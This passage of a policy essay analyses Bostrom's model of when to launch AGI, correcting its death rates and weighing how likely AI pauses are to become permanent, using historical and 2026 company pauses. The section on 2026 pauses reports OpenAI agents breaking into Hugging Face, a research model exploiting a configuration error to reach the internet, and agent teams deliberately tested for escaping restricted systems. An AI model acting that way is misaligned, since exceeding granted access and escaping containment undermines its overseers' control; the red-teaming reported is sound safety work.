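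This advice assumes that hurrying doesn't make the system more dangerous. In the model, AGI built today carries the same 20 percent risk whether its developers took care or raced. If rushing makes each step riskier, as it can in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the case for speeding up weakens or disappears. The plan also requires someone to stop just when a finished AGI would bring the most money and power. Bostrom himself warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

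In practice, nobody will know how dangerous the system is. In another version, Bostrom treats seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. Researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by another fifth, and it fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. On the schedule above, people launch after about 1.4 years on average if the system started with a 1 percent risk, and after almost nine years if it started at 99 percent. Testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. On a schedule with faster progress after the first 1.3 years, testing makes the average launch two years earlier, because people can launch a system sooner if it keeps passing.

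A fixed-length delay is a poor design if good tests exist. Most proposals to delay until a condition is met, such as the Statement on Superintelligence, are closer to what Bostrom recommends here than proposals to delay until a set date, though he would accept a far higher risk than the conditional proposals allow.

### With realistic death rates, the wait gets longer

Bostrom's formula applies the same death rate to everyone in every year. He chose 2.5 percent because it gives the average person 40 more years of life. But at that rate about 200 million people would die in the first year, compared with the actual number of about 62 million, or 0.76 percent of the world's population.

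Most people have a low chance of dying this year and a high one in old age, so a population with an average of 40 years left will have few deaths in the next decade and many later. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the same average but puts too many of the deaths early. At that rate, 22 percent of the people alive today would be dead in ten years, while the true figure is probably about 8 percent. This doesn't affect the 97 percent result, because the choice between launching and never launching depends on the average remaining lifespan. But the choice to delay by a few years depends on the deaths during those years, which the formula overstates by a factor of about three.

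The next table gives new calculations that use Bostrom's formula, without discounting or improvements in quality of life, and change only the death rate. The 0.76 percent column does not account for people aging during the delay. In the last column, the death rate among people alive today rises from 0.76 percent to about 0.9 percent after ten years and 1.1 percent after twenty, as a rough substitute for a full life table.

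| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Death rate 2.5% | Death rate 0.76% | Death rate rising from 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | At once | At once | At once |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 years | 11.3 years | 9.7 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20.0 years | 17.2 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years | 5.5 years |

In the 20 percent case, the best wait rises from eight months to about ten years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 7 percent. The lower and upper limits on the wait are 0.7 and 11.3 years. The realistic answer is close to the upper limit because only deaths before the launch affect when it should happen, and later deaths matter only to someone who never launches.

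Recalculating the best delay every year would still lead to a launch, because each year of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe and so shortens the best remaining wait. One commenter suspected that launch would never come, since a new population would get the same three-year wait each time, but that would require the risk to return to its starting level every year. Recalculating does have a small effect with realistic death rates, because each new calculation includes the children born since the last one. This keeps the average death rate near 0.76 percent and the total wait near 11 years.

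The correction shrinks if people want AI for more than long life. With 3 percent discounting, a 20 percent risk and a life twice as good after the launch, it is best to launch at once under Bostrom's death rate and to wait a little over two years under the realistic one. The correction also shrinks if safety work slows down as he expects, with the risk falling by 70 percent a year at first, then 25, then 5. On that schedule, with realistic death rates, the best pause is still only 1.3 years for a 20 percent risk and 6.3 years for a 50 percent risk, even if people care only about how long they live. A ten-year delay is best for living people only if safety keeps improving at a good pace throughout.

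In Bostrom's results, the best length for a pause also depends heavily on the death rate. If medicine cuts mortality to 1/1400 without superintelligence, the best pause after AGI in his model rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a 50 percent risk, or to 15 years with less discounting. If the world instead becomes more dangerous as AGI approaches and the death rate doubles, the best pause for a 20 percent risk falls from 1.3 years to less than seven months. He thinks the death rate is more likely to rise than fall in the short run, because terrorists could quickly use new AI for weapons, while new medicines need years of trials.

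### The old, the young and the poor

An average also hides large differences between people. An 80-year-old in a rich country has about a 5 percent chance of dying within a year. For her, the formula says to launch at once in the 20 percent case, and it would say so at any risk up to about 32 percent. A 40-year-old has a chance of about 0.2 percent, which doubles roughly every eight years. He does best to wait about 13 years. (These two figures are also new.)

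Bostrom agrees that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch, and so should the poor, who have less to lose and more to gain. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many welfare economists do, would shorten the best delay for the world as a whole.

Bostrom considers the view that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life, so further years add little. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best delay is significantly longer. He rejects the view because he thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

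Old people also care about their grandchildren, who could wait longer, and young people care about parents and grandparents who can't. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. As the world ages, a larger share of people gain from an early launch. If voters followed their own interests, the median voter of 2050 would want a shorter delay than today's median voter.

### Adding population decline

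Binder's and Bostrom's models contain no births and no economy, so they can't account for a shrinking population slowing research. The resulting loss of income is small enough to add separately. In Jones's growth model, with a population shrinking by 0.5 percent a year, the loss is about 0.05 percent of income for each year of waiting, averaged over fifty years.

If each year of delay destroys 0.05 percent of the value of everyone's future, on top of the deaths, the effect in Bostrom's formula is the same as raising the death rate from 2.5 to 2.55 percent. Population decline then shortens the best wait in the 20 percent case from 0.67 to 0.52 years, or by about two months. With the realistic, rising death rate, it shortens a wait of 9.7 years by about six months.

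Even these estimates are too high. They count a loss of 0.05 percent of income as equal to a 0.05 percent chance of death, although Clancy values a year of life at about three times a year's income. They also assume the loss is permanent, but AI would probably restore growth. Over the first three years, the loss in Jones's model is less than 0.01 percent a year. Misjudging the yearly fall in AI risk by half a percentage point would matter more than this, and nobody can measure that fall to within several points.

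In Binder's model, lower income doesn't matter. Population decline would shorten the best delay only if it made extinction or a permanent failure to build safe AI more likely each year.

### How much risk is growth worth?

The benefits in Bostrom's models are mostly extra years of life. Charles Jones asks what risk people should accept for economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises, a planner can use an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same small risk of extinction every year. The planner chooses how long to run it before switching it off for good.

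Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone, and that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it today. If every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, at a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If each doubling improves life by only half as much as the last one, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4 percent, because people who are already comfortable would gain too little from becoming much richer to justify a longer risk.

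If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 4 percent to 25 percent or more. A simple calculation gives a similar number. Suppose people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year and discount the future by another 1 percent, so the rest of life is worth $1/0.02 = 50$ years to them. Halving the death rate raises this to $1/0.015 \approx 67$ years. They would then accept up to a 25 percent chance of losing everything, even if they got no richer.

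Jones's result weakens the purely economic case for speed. Someone who expects AI to bring rapid growth but few cures should accept only a small risk to get it, and should be willing to wait if waiting makes AI safer. They could reasonably accept a much larger risk if they expected AI to defeat ageing. Population decline during a delay is mostly an economic concern, since its main harm is slower income growth.

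Waiting achieves nothing in Jones's basic model, because the yearly risk never changes. Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the possibility of pausing to work on safety, and lets the economy grow without AI. With that growth, people give up less by pausing, because they still get richer while they wait, and they have more to lose when they launch. The post's original table of best pauses is unreliable. According to a note from August 2025, the code stopped at a solution that was better than others close to it, without checking distant ones. The corrected code finds some cases where a pause is best. The same mistake is easy to make in Binder's model if safety work slows for a while, since launching now can be better than waiting one year but worse than waiting ten.

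Houlden's version could account for falling births by assuming slower growth without AI, which would increase the loss from a pause. But in Jones's model of a shrinking population, the growth rate after ten years is only about 0.03 percentage points lower than with a constant population. None of the models that Binder, Bostrom, Jones and Houlden built to weigh AI risk includes this slowing of research by a shrinking population.

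### Leaving out future generations

Bostrom's critics mostly accept his mathematics but object to whom he counts. He is open about counting only people who already exist. He writes that he had planned a second analysis from the impersonal view but set it aside because the paper was getting too long, and that he may never do it.

Häggström calls this a "deniability clause". If readers find the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can answer that they follow only from a view he was exploring. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for the order in which he publishes his work, especially when the work he postpones may come too late. He also fears that policymakers will take the recommendations literally.

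In the discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixed view, and that it's useful to work out the parts separately. He asked whether critics would also condemn his earlier papers, such as *Astronomical Waste*, which focus mostly on the impersonal view. He said the impersonal view is even further from how governments make decisions.

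This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker one of how he presents it. As one commenter pointed out, he states outright that surgery is the right comparison for superintelligence, when this follows only if future generations don't count. Someone who reads only the abstract learns that the stance is person-affecting, but may not realise that it determines most of the answer.

Another commenter tested how much concern for future generations changes the wait. He kept Bostrom's basic model but supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to wait longer for the sake of all future generations. In the 20 percent case, this lengthens the wait from eight months to almost eleven years and lowers the risk at launch from 19 to 6 percent. With the realistic death rate, the wait grows from just under ten years to about 27, and the risk falls to about 1 percent.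 The 27-year wait is close to the 29 years that Binder's model gives for people who care only about humanity's survival.

A modest concern for later generations can therefore justify a delay of decades instead of a short one, provided that safety work keeps cutting the risk by a tenth every year. If the risk instead falls by only 2 percent a year after the first few years, as in Bostrom's schedule, twenty more years at that pace would lower a risk of 8 percent only to about 5 percent, while more than a fifth of the people alive at the start would die.

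## Whether a pause would end on time

In Jones's growth model, a population decline of 0.5 percent a year adds only about 0.02 percent of income to the cost of a three-year pause, but 2.4 percent if people keep extending the pause to fifty years. If a three-year pause has a 10 percent chance of lasting fifty years, the expected loss from population decline is about 0.26 percent of income, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the possible overrun. Even a 1 percent chance of an overrun would account for about half of the expected loss.

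For anyone worried about falling birth rates, the announced length of a pause matters less than the chance that it becomes permanent. But many of the pressures that keep a pause from becoming permanent, such as rivals catching up or investors losing patience, can also end it before the safety work is done.

### How a pause could become a halt

Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban", or that people could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He describes several ways this could happen.

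One reason a pause might not end on time is that people put off each launch date when it arrives. They often care far more about today than about next year, a tendency psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. An ordinary discount rate would have to be about 50 percent a minute to explain that hesitation.

Suppose people count the danger of a launch as a loss of 20 on the day and its later benefits as a gain of 30, and give half weight to everything beyond this year. A launch planned for next year looks worthwhile, since the gain counts as 15 and the loss as 10. When the day comes, the loss counts as the full 20 and the gain still counts as 15, so they postpone. Each year they can sincerely plan to launch the next year, as long as these values stay the same. If safety work brings the loss below 15, they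 launch.

Generational change could have a similar effect even if everyone is consistent. The people who control the decision will mostly be neither very old nor very sick, so waiting is in their interest. By the time they would be ready to launch, younger people with their own reasons to wait may have replaced them.

Bostrom doesn't quantify this effect, but it can be calculated from his formula. If the catastrophe probability starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for a 40-year-old is 13 years. If the people in charge are always 40, the wait grows to about 27 years, because their own risk of dying never rises. If the catastrophe probability falls by only 2 percent a year, they wait about 61 years. So this mechanism can extend a pause from a decade to several decades, but it makes the pause endless only if safety work stalls.

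Bureaucracy and stigma are harder to escape, because they can prolong a pause after the danger has fallen. Bostrom fears that a pause would create rules and compliance work that add costs without reducing the risks, and that these could harden into a permanent abandonment of the technology. An agency that enforces a ban also has an incentive to keep it, because people would blame the agency for permitting a system that caused a disaster, but few would blame it for a cure that arrived ten years late.

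Bostrom thinks a pause is less likely to run too long if officials impose it for practical reasons than if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatizes the very idea of superintelligence. He also worries that a pause could cause a recession and general pessimism, with people fighting over limited resources. It isn't clear whether this would shorten or lengthen the pause. Poorer voters might want AI's benefits more urgently, or they might trust the companies promising those benefits even less.

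### What brings pauses to an end

Competition is the strongest force against an endless pause. Bostrom thinks it would probably prevent one when several developers can launch. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

In an international pause, each country gains by continuing in secret while the others stop, and even a false accusation of cheating can end the agreement. Something similar happened after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, at first for a year on the American side. They kept extending the arrangement until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The pause lasted longer than first announced, but it ended before anyone had solved the problem it was meant to address.

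Progress in computing could end an AI pause in a similar way. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, developers can make a sudden jump in capability when it is lifted, which Bostrom considers riskier than steady progress. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, and then no government can enforce it.

An expiry clause is a safer way to end a pause because the pause ends unless its supporters win a vote to continue it. Without the clause, supporters of AI would have to win a vote to end the pause. But legislators can renew an expiring law indefinitely, especially if they attach the renewal to a bill they have to pass anyway.

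Commercial pressure also works against a long pause. Anthropic made its waiting period much shorter than the one Amodei wants for the industry, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors who want new models as soon as possible. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier. The company was worth 2 trillion dollars on the first day and around 1.3 trillion by the time of the announcement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Shareholders who bought at these prices will object to a pause that lasts for years.

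A long enough pause could destroy the companies that would lobby to end it. Frontier developers depend on constant investment, and investors would leave if the law kept these companies from building anything new for a decade. The political pressure to resume would then weaken as the pause went on.

### Three types of pause

Bostrom distinguishes three types of pause by who imposes them, and the risk of permanence rises from the first to the third.

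| Type | What would end it | Risk that it becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | Low |
| One government imposes a moratorium | That government lifts it, or foreign competition forces it to | Higher |
| Many governments agree on a prohibition | They agree to lift it, or one of them defects | Highest |

A developer with a six-month lead can spend some or all of it on extra safety work and still launch first. This needs no new agency, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The drawback is that the pause can't last longer than the lead, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. If the case for caution is very clear, the competitor might agree to stop too, which would extend the pause, but more companies would eventually reach the same point.

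A national moratorium can last longer, because domestic competitors have to stop too. It also brings bureaucracy and political stigma. Bostrom also warns that if the law exempts national security, work would move from civilian companies to the military, with less public oversight and possibly less competent safety research. In that case, a moratorium that never ended would deny people the medical and economic benefits of AI without sparing them its dangers.

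Governments could instead allow new systems once they meet a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this may be better in theory but hard to define precisely enough. A vague standard also makes it easy for a cautious regulator to keep refusing approval.

An international prohibition with strict verification avoids some of these problems, since no country's army could carry on alone. That makes it the most likely of the three to become permanent, because under the other two someone can keep developing AI, and their progress puts pressure on everyone who has stopped. Bostrom also fears that the enforcement system could become a global totalitarian one. If enforcement is loose, development continues in the least cooperative countries.

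He sees a middle course for two countries in close competition. The United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify that their biggest AI centres are idle. Such a deal would need much less administration than a global ban, and each side could resume when the period ended.

### How much risk of permanence a pause can bear

Permanence can cancel the benefit of a pause even if it is unlikely. The following calculation is new, not Bostrom's. Let a good future with advanced AI be worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a future in which nobody ever builds advanced AI $w$. Launching now carries a catastrophe probability of 20 percent, so it is worth 0.80. A pause cuts the probability to 15 percent but has a chance $q$ of becoming permanent. It is worth having if

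$$(1-q)\times 0.85 + q\,w > 0.80, \quad \text{so} \quad q < \frac{0.05}{0.85-w}$$

If a future without advanced AI is worth nothing, the chance that a pause becomes permanent has to stay below about 6 percent. If that future is worth half as much as a good AI future, the limit is about 14 percent.

| Catastrophe probability | $w = 0$ | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 20% to 19% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 17% |
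| Falls from 20% to 15% | 5.9% | 8.3% | 14% | 50% |
| Falls from 20% to 10% | 11% | 15% | 25% | 67% |

The acceptable chance of a pause becoming permanent depends on how much the pause reduces the risk of catastrophe, so a low chance of permanence isn't enough to recommend one type of pause over another. A six-week delay by one company might cut the probability of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. It would be worth having only if its chance of becoming permanent were below 0.1 to 0.3 percent, which seems easily true when competitors are a few months behind. An international prohibition might cut the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points, so it could be worth having even with a far higher chance of permanence, but it is also far more likely to become permanent.

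Population decline lowers $w$, because a world that never builds advanced AI will be worse if it also runs short of people and ideas. If $w$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the limit in the middle row falls from 14 to 11 percent. Population decline makes almost no difference to someone who already puts $w$ near zero, as anyone who accepts the figures in *Astronomical Waste* must. It therefore matters most in this calculation to people who otherwise think life without advanced AI would go fairly well.

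For people alive today, Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 remaining years make $w$ about 0.03, so the limit is again about 6 percent. With his 3 percent discounting, $w$ is about 0.56 and the limit is 17 percent. These limits leave out people who die during the pause. Without discounting, three years of such deaths alone lower the limit from 6 to about 4 percent.

A pause that overran by fifty years would still end, and how bad the delay would be depends on whose lives count. If some other disaster had a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending humanity's prospects, fifty years of waiting would cut the chance of reaching a good AI future from 85 to about 81 percent, still slightly above the 80 percent chance from launching now. Someone who counts all future generations could therefore accept a fifty-year overrun even if it were guaranteed, as long as people really did resume afterwards. But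 roughly half of the people alive today would be dead by then. If only they count, and later years matter as much as earlier ones, a three-year pause is worthwhile only if its chance of lasting fifty years is below about 9 percent.

### Five older pauses

Governments and scientists have stopped work on other technologies before, and the results differ widely.

| Pause | Start | What was meant to end it | What happened |
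|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | A scientific review of the hazards | Scientists agreed in February 1975 to resume most of them |
| US funding for gain-of-function research | October 2014 | A new government policy | Ended in December 2017 |
| EU approval of genetically modified crops | October 1998 | Rules on labelling and tracing | Approvals for import resumed in 2004, but hardly any for planting |
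| Civil supersonic flight over US land | 1973 | Nothing | President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025 |
| Editing the human germline for births | 2015 | Evidence of safety and broad public agreement | Continues |

Supporters of an AI pause most like to cite the pause in recombinant DNA research. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Participants at that meeting, held at Asilomar in California in February 1975, agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. The scientists who had stopped their work wanted to resume it, and they had arranged in advance how they would decide.

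The NIH committee that oversaw this research far outlasted the pause. The agency set it up in 1974 and replaced it in 2019 with a committee on new biotechnologies. In between, the agency relaxed its rules several times as experience showed the work to be safer than people had feared. An oversight body can evidently last for decades without prolonging the original pause.

Gain-of-function research changes a virus in ways that may make it more infectious or deadlier. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for such work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS while it drew up a new policy. Its advisory board delivered recommendations in May 2016, but the government took another 19 months to adopt a policy and lift the pause. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research, with another policy due within 120 days.

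Even pauses with a set end date have run over. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that made bird flu more transmissible between mammals, but it lasted a year. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT, but it lasted seven months. In both cases, agreeing on conditions for resuming took longer than the group had allowed.

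The European case comes closer to Bostrom's worry about stigma. The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999, five governments said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling the products and tracing them through the food supply. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, while the United States, Canada and Argentina were challenging the halt at the World Trade Organization. It resumed approving crops for import the following year.

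Very little changed for farmers. The next crop the EU approved for planting was a potato in 2010, and its maker withdrew it from Europe two years later. In 2015, the EU let governments ban planting for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did. The governments had met their stated condition, but many voters still disliked the technology and few European politicians had anything to gain from defending it.

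The ban on supersonic flight is the longest of the five. In 1973, the US Federal Aviation Administration prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise of sonic booms. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so even a quiet supersonic airliner would have broken it. It had no expiry date, and for decades it had few powerful opponents, since Congress had cut off money for an American supersonic airliner in 1971. The order to repeal it came after 52 years, when a startup called Boom Supersonic was building a supersonic airliner and campaigning for the change. High fuel costs would have limited supersonic travel anyway, so the ban is not the only reason for its absence.

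Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child's descendants can inherit. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit said that using it to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until researchers had shown it to be safe and society broadly agreed. That month, the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials of germline editing. The ban expires with each annual spending law, but Congress has kept renewing it.

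In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls, and a court later sent him to prison. His defection strengthened the pause on such editing. The next year, Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a worldwide moratorium of perhaps five years, and in 2025 three professional and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium. Defection ends a pause only if others feel they have to follow. No country feared falling behind in edited babies, but a country that learned of a rival's secret AI programme probably would fear falling behind in AI.

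### The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work twice in 2026 and resumed within weeks both times. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August while staff tested smaller ones. *Path to Astra*, published in September, reported that the run restarted on 28 August.

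The September pause has also ended. It began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training on 1 October, after fixing these flaws and improving its monitoring. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days.

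OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described other weaknesses in its internal systems, which they had found in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. For three weeks, outsiders weren't told that the pause was over, and the company alone had judged that it was safe to resume. A company that can make this decision alone is unlikely to pause forever, but the public has little assurance that the pause lasted long enough.

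Pausing can set an AI company back against its rivals, which gives it a strong reason to keep pauses short. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements in August, and estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. It later said that the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

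Anthropic's pretraining delay is a better test of whether a pause can end on schedule, because the company named the end date, January 2027, in advance. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that, unlike OpenAI in September, Anthropic acted without being prompted by a security incident. The delay is mainly meant to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and improve its alignment, according to the passage from Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

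The delay would end in January at the earliest. UNN reports that Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then, and might lengthen the 14-day waiting period over time. If Anthropic extended the delay by a few weeks because its security work was late, it would be doing what it promised, so the extension would not be a sign of a permanent halt.

OpenAI's latest proposal could lead to a much longer pause. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as confidence in safety grows. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the main test at the first one would be whether people can monitor the model. But OpenAI also says that models have become harder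 to monitor as they have become more capable, NDTV Profit reports. If that continues and nobody finds a better way to monitor them, developers might never meet the condition, and the first threshold would become a permanent limit that nobody voted for. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, so it seems prepared to accept that outcome.

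### How far these cases support a rate

Estimating $q$ from the share of older pauses that ended depends mostly on how one counts, because there are only five cases. Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research resumed. The European stop ended for importers but hardly for farmers. The supersonic ban lasted 52 years before a president ordered its repeal. Germline editing has been on hold for eleven years, which critics of the technique might call a pause working as intended. Depending on these choices, between one and three of the five pauses, or 20 to 60 percent, count as failures to end on time.

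Those figures are all above the limits of 6 and 14 percent, but they aren't good estimates of the risk for AI. People remember these five pauses because they were long, controversial or unusually successful. Many short pauses ended without anyone outside the field noticing, and including them would give a lower rate. People may also have abandoned some technologies so completely that nobody thinks of them as paused.

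Even if all five pauses had ended promptly, the true share of pauses that become permanent could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. Ruling out a share of 6 percent would require 49 comparable pauses that had all ended, and ruling out 14 percent would require 20. There is even less evidence about overruns of fifty years, because only two of the five pauses began more than fifty years ago. One ended after seven months and the other lasted 52 years.

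The 2026 company pauses ended quickly, but they are weak evidence that a legislature or treaty organisation would end a pause on time. They were the type of pause that Bostrom considers least likely to become permanent, and the managers who stopped the work could also restart it.

The older cases are more useful for showing which conditions make a pause last. The two pauses that clearly ended had a definite process for deciding when to resume, and influential scientists who wanted to go back to work. The supersonic ban had neither for most of the time it was in force, and European farmers who wanted new crops faced a hostile public even after the original conditions had been met. AI has far richer and more determined supporters than any of these technologies had, so a permanent halt is less likely in the first few years. A decade of enforced global prohibition would weaken those supporters,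 but no past case shows how quickly that would happen.
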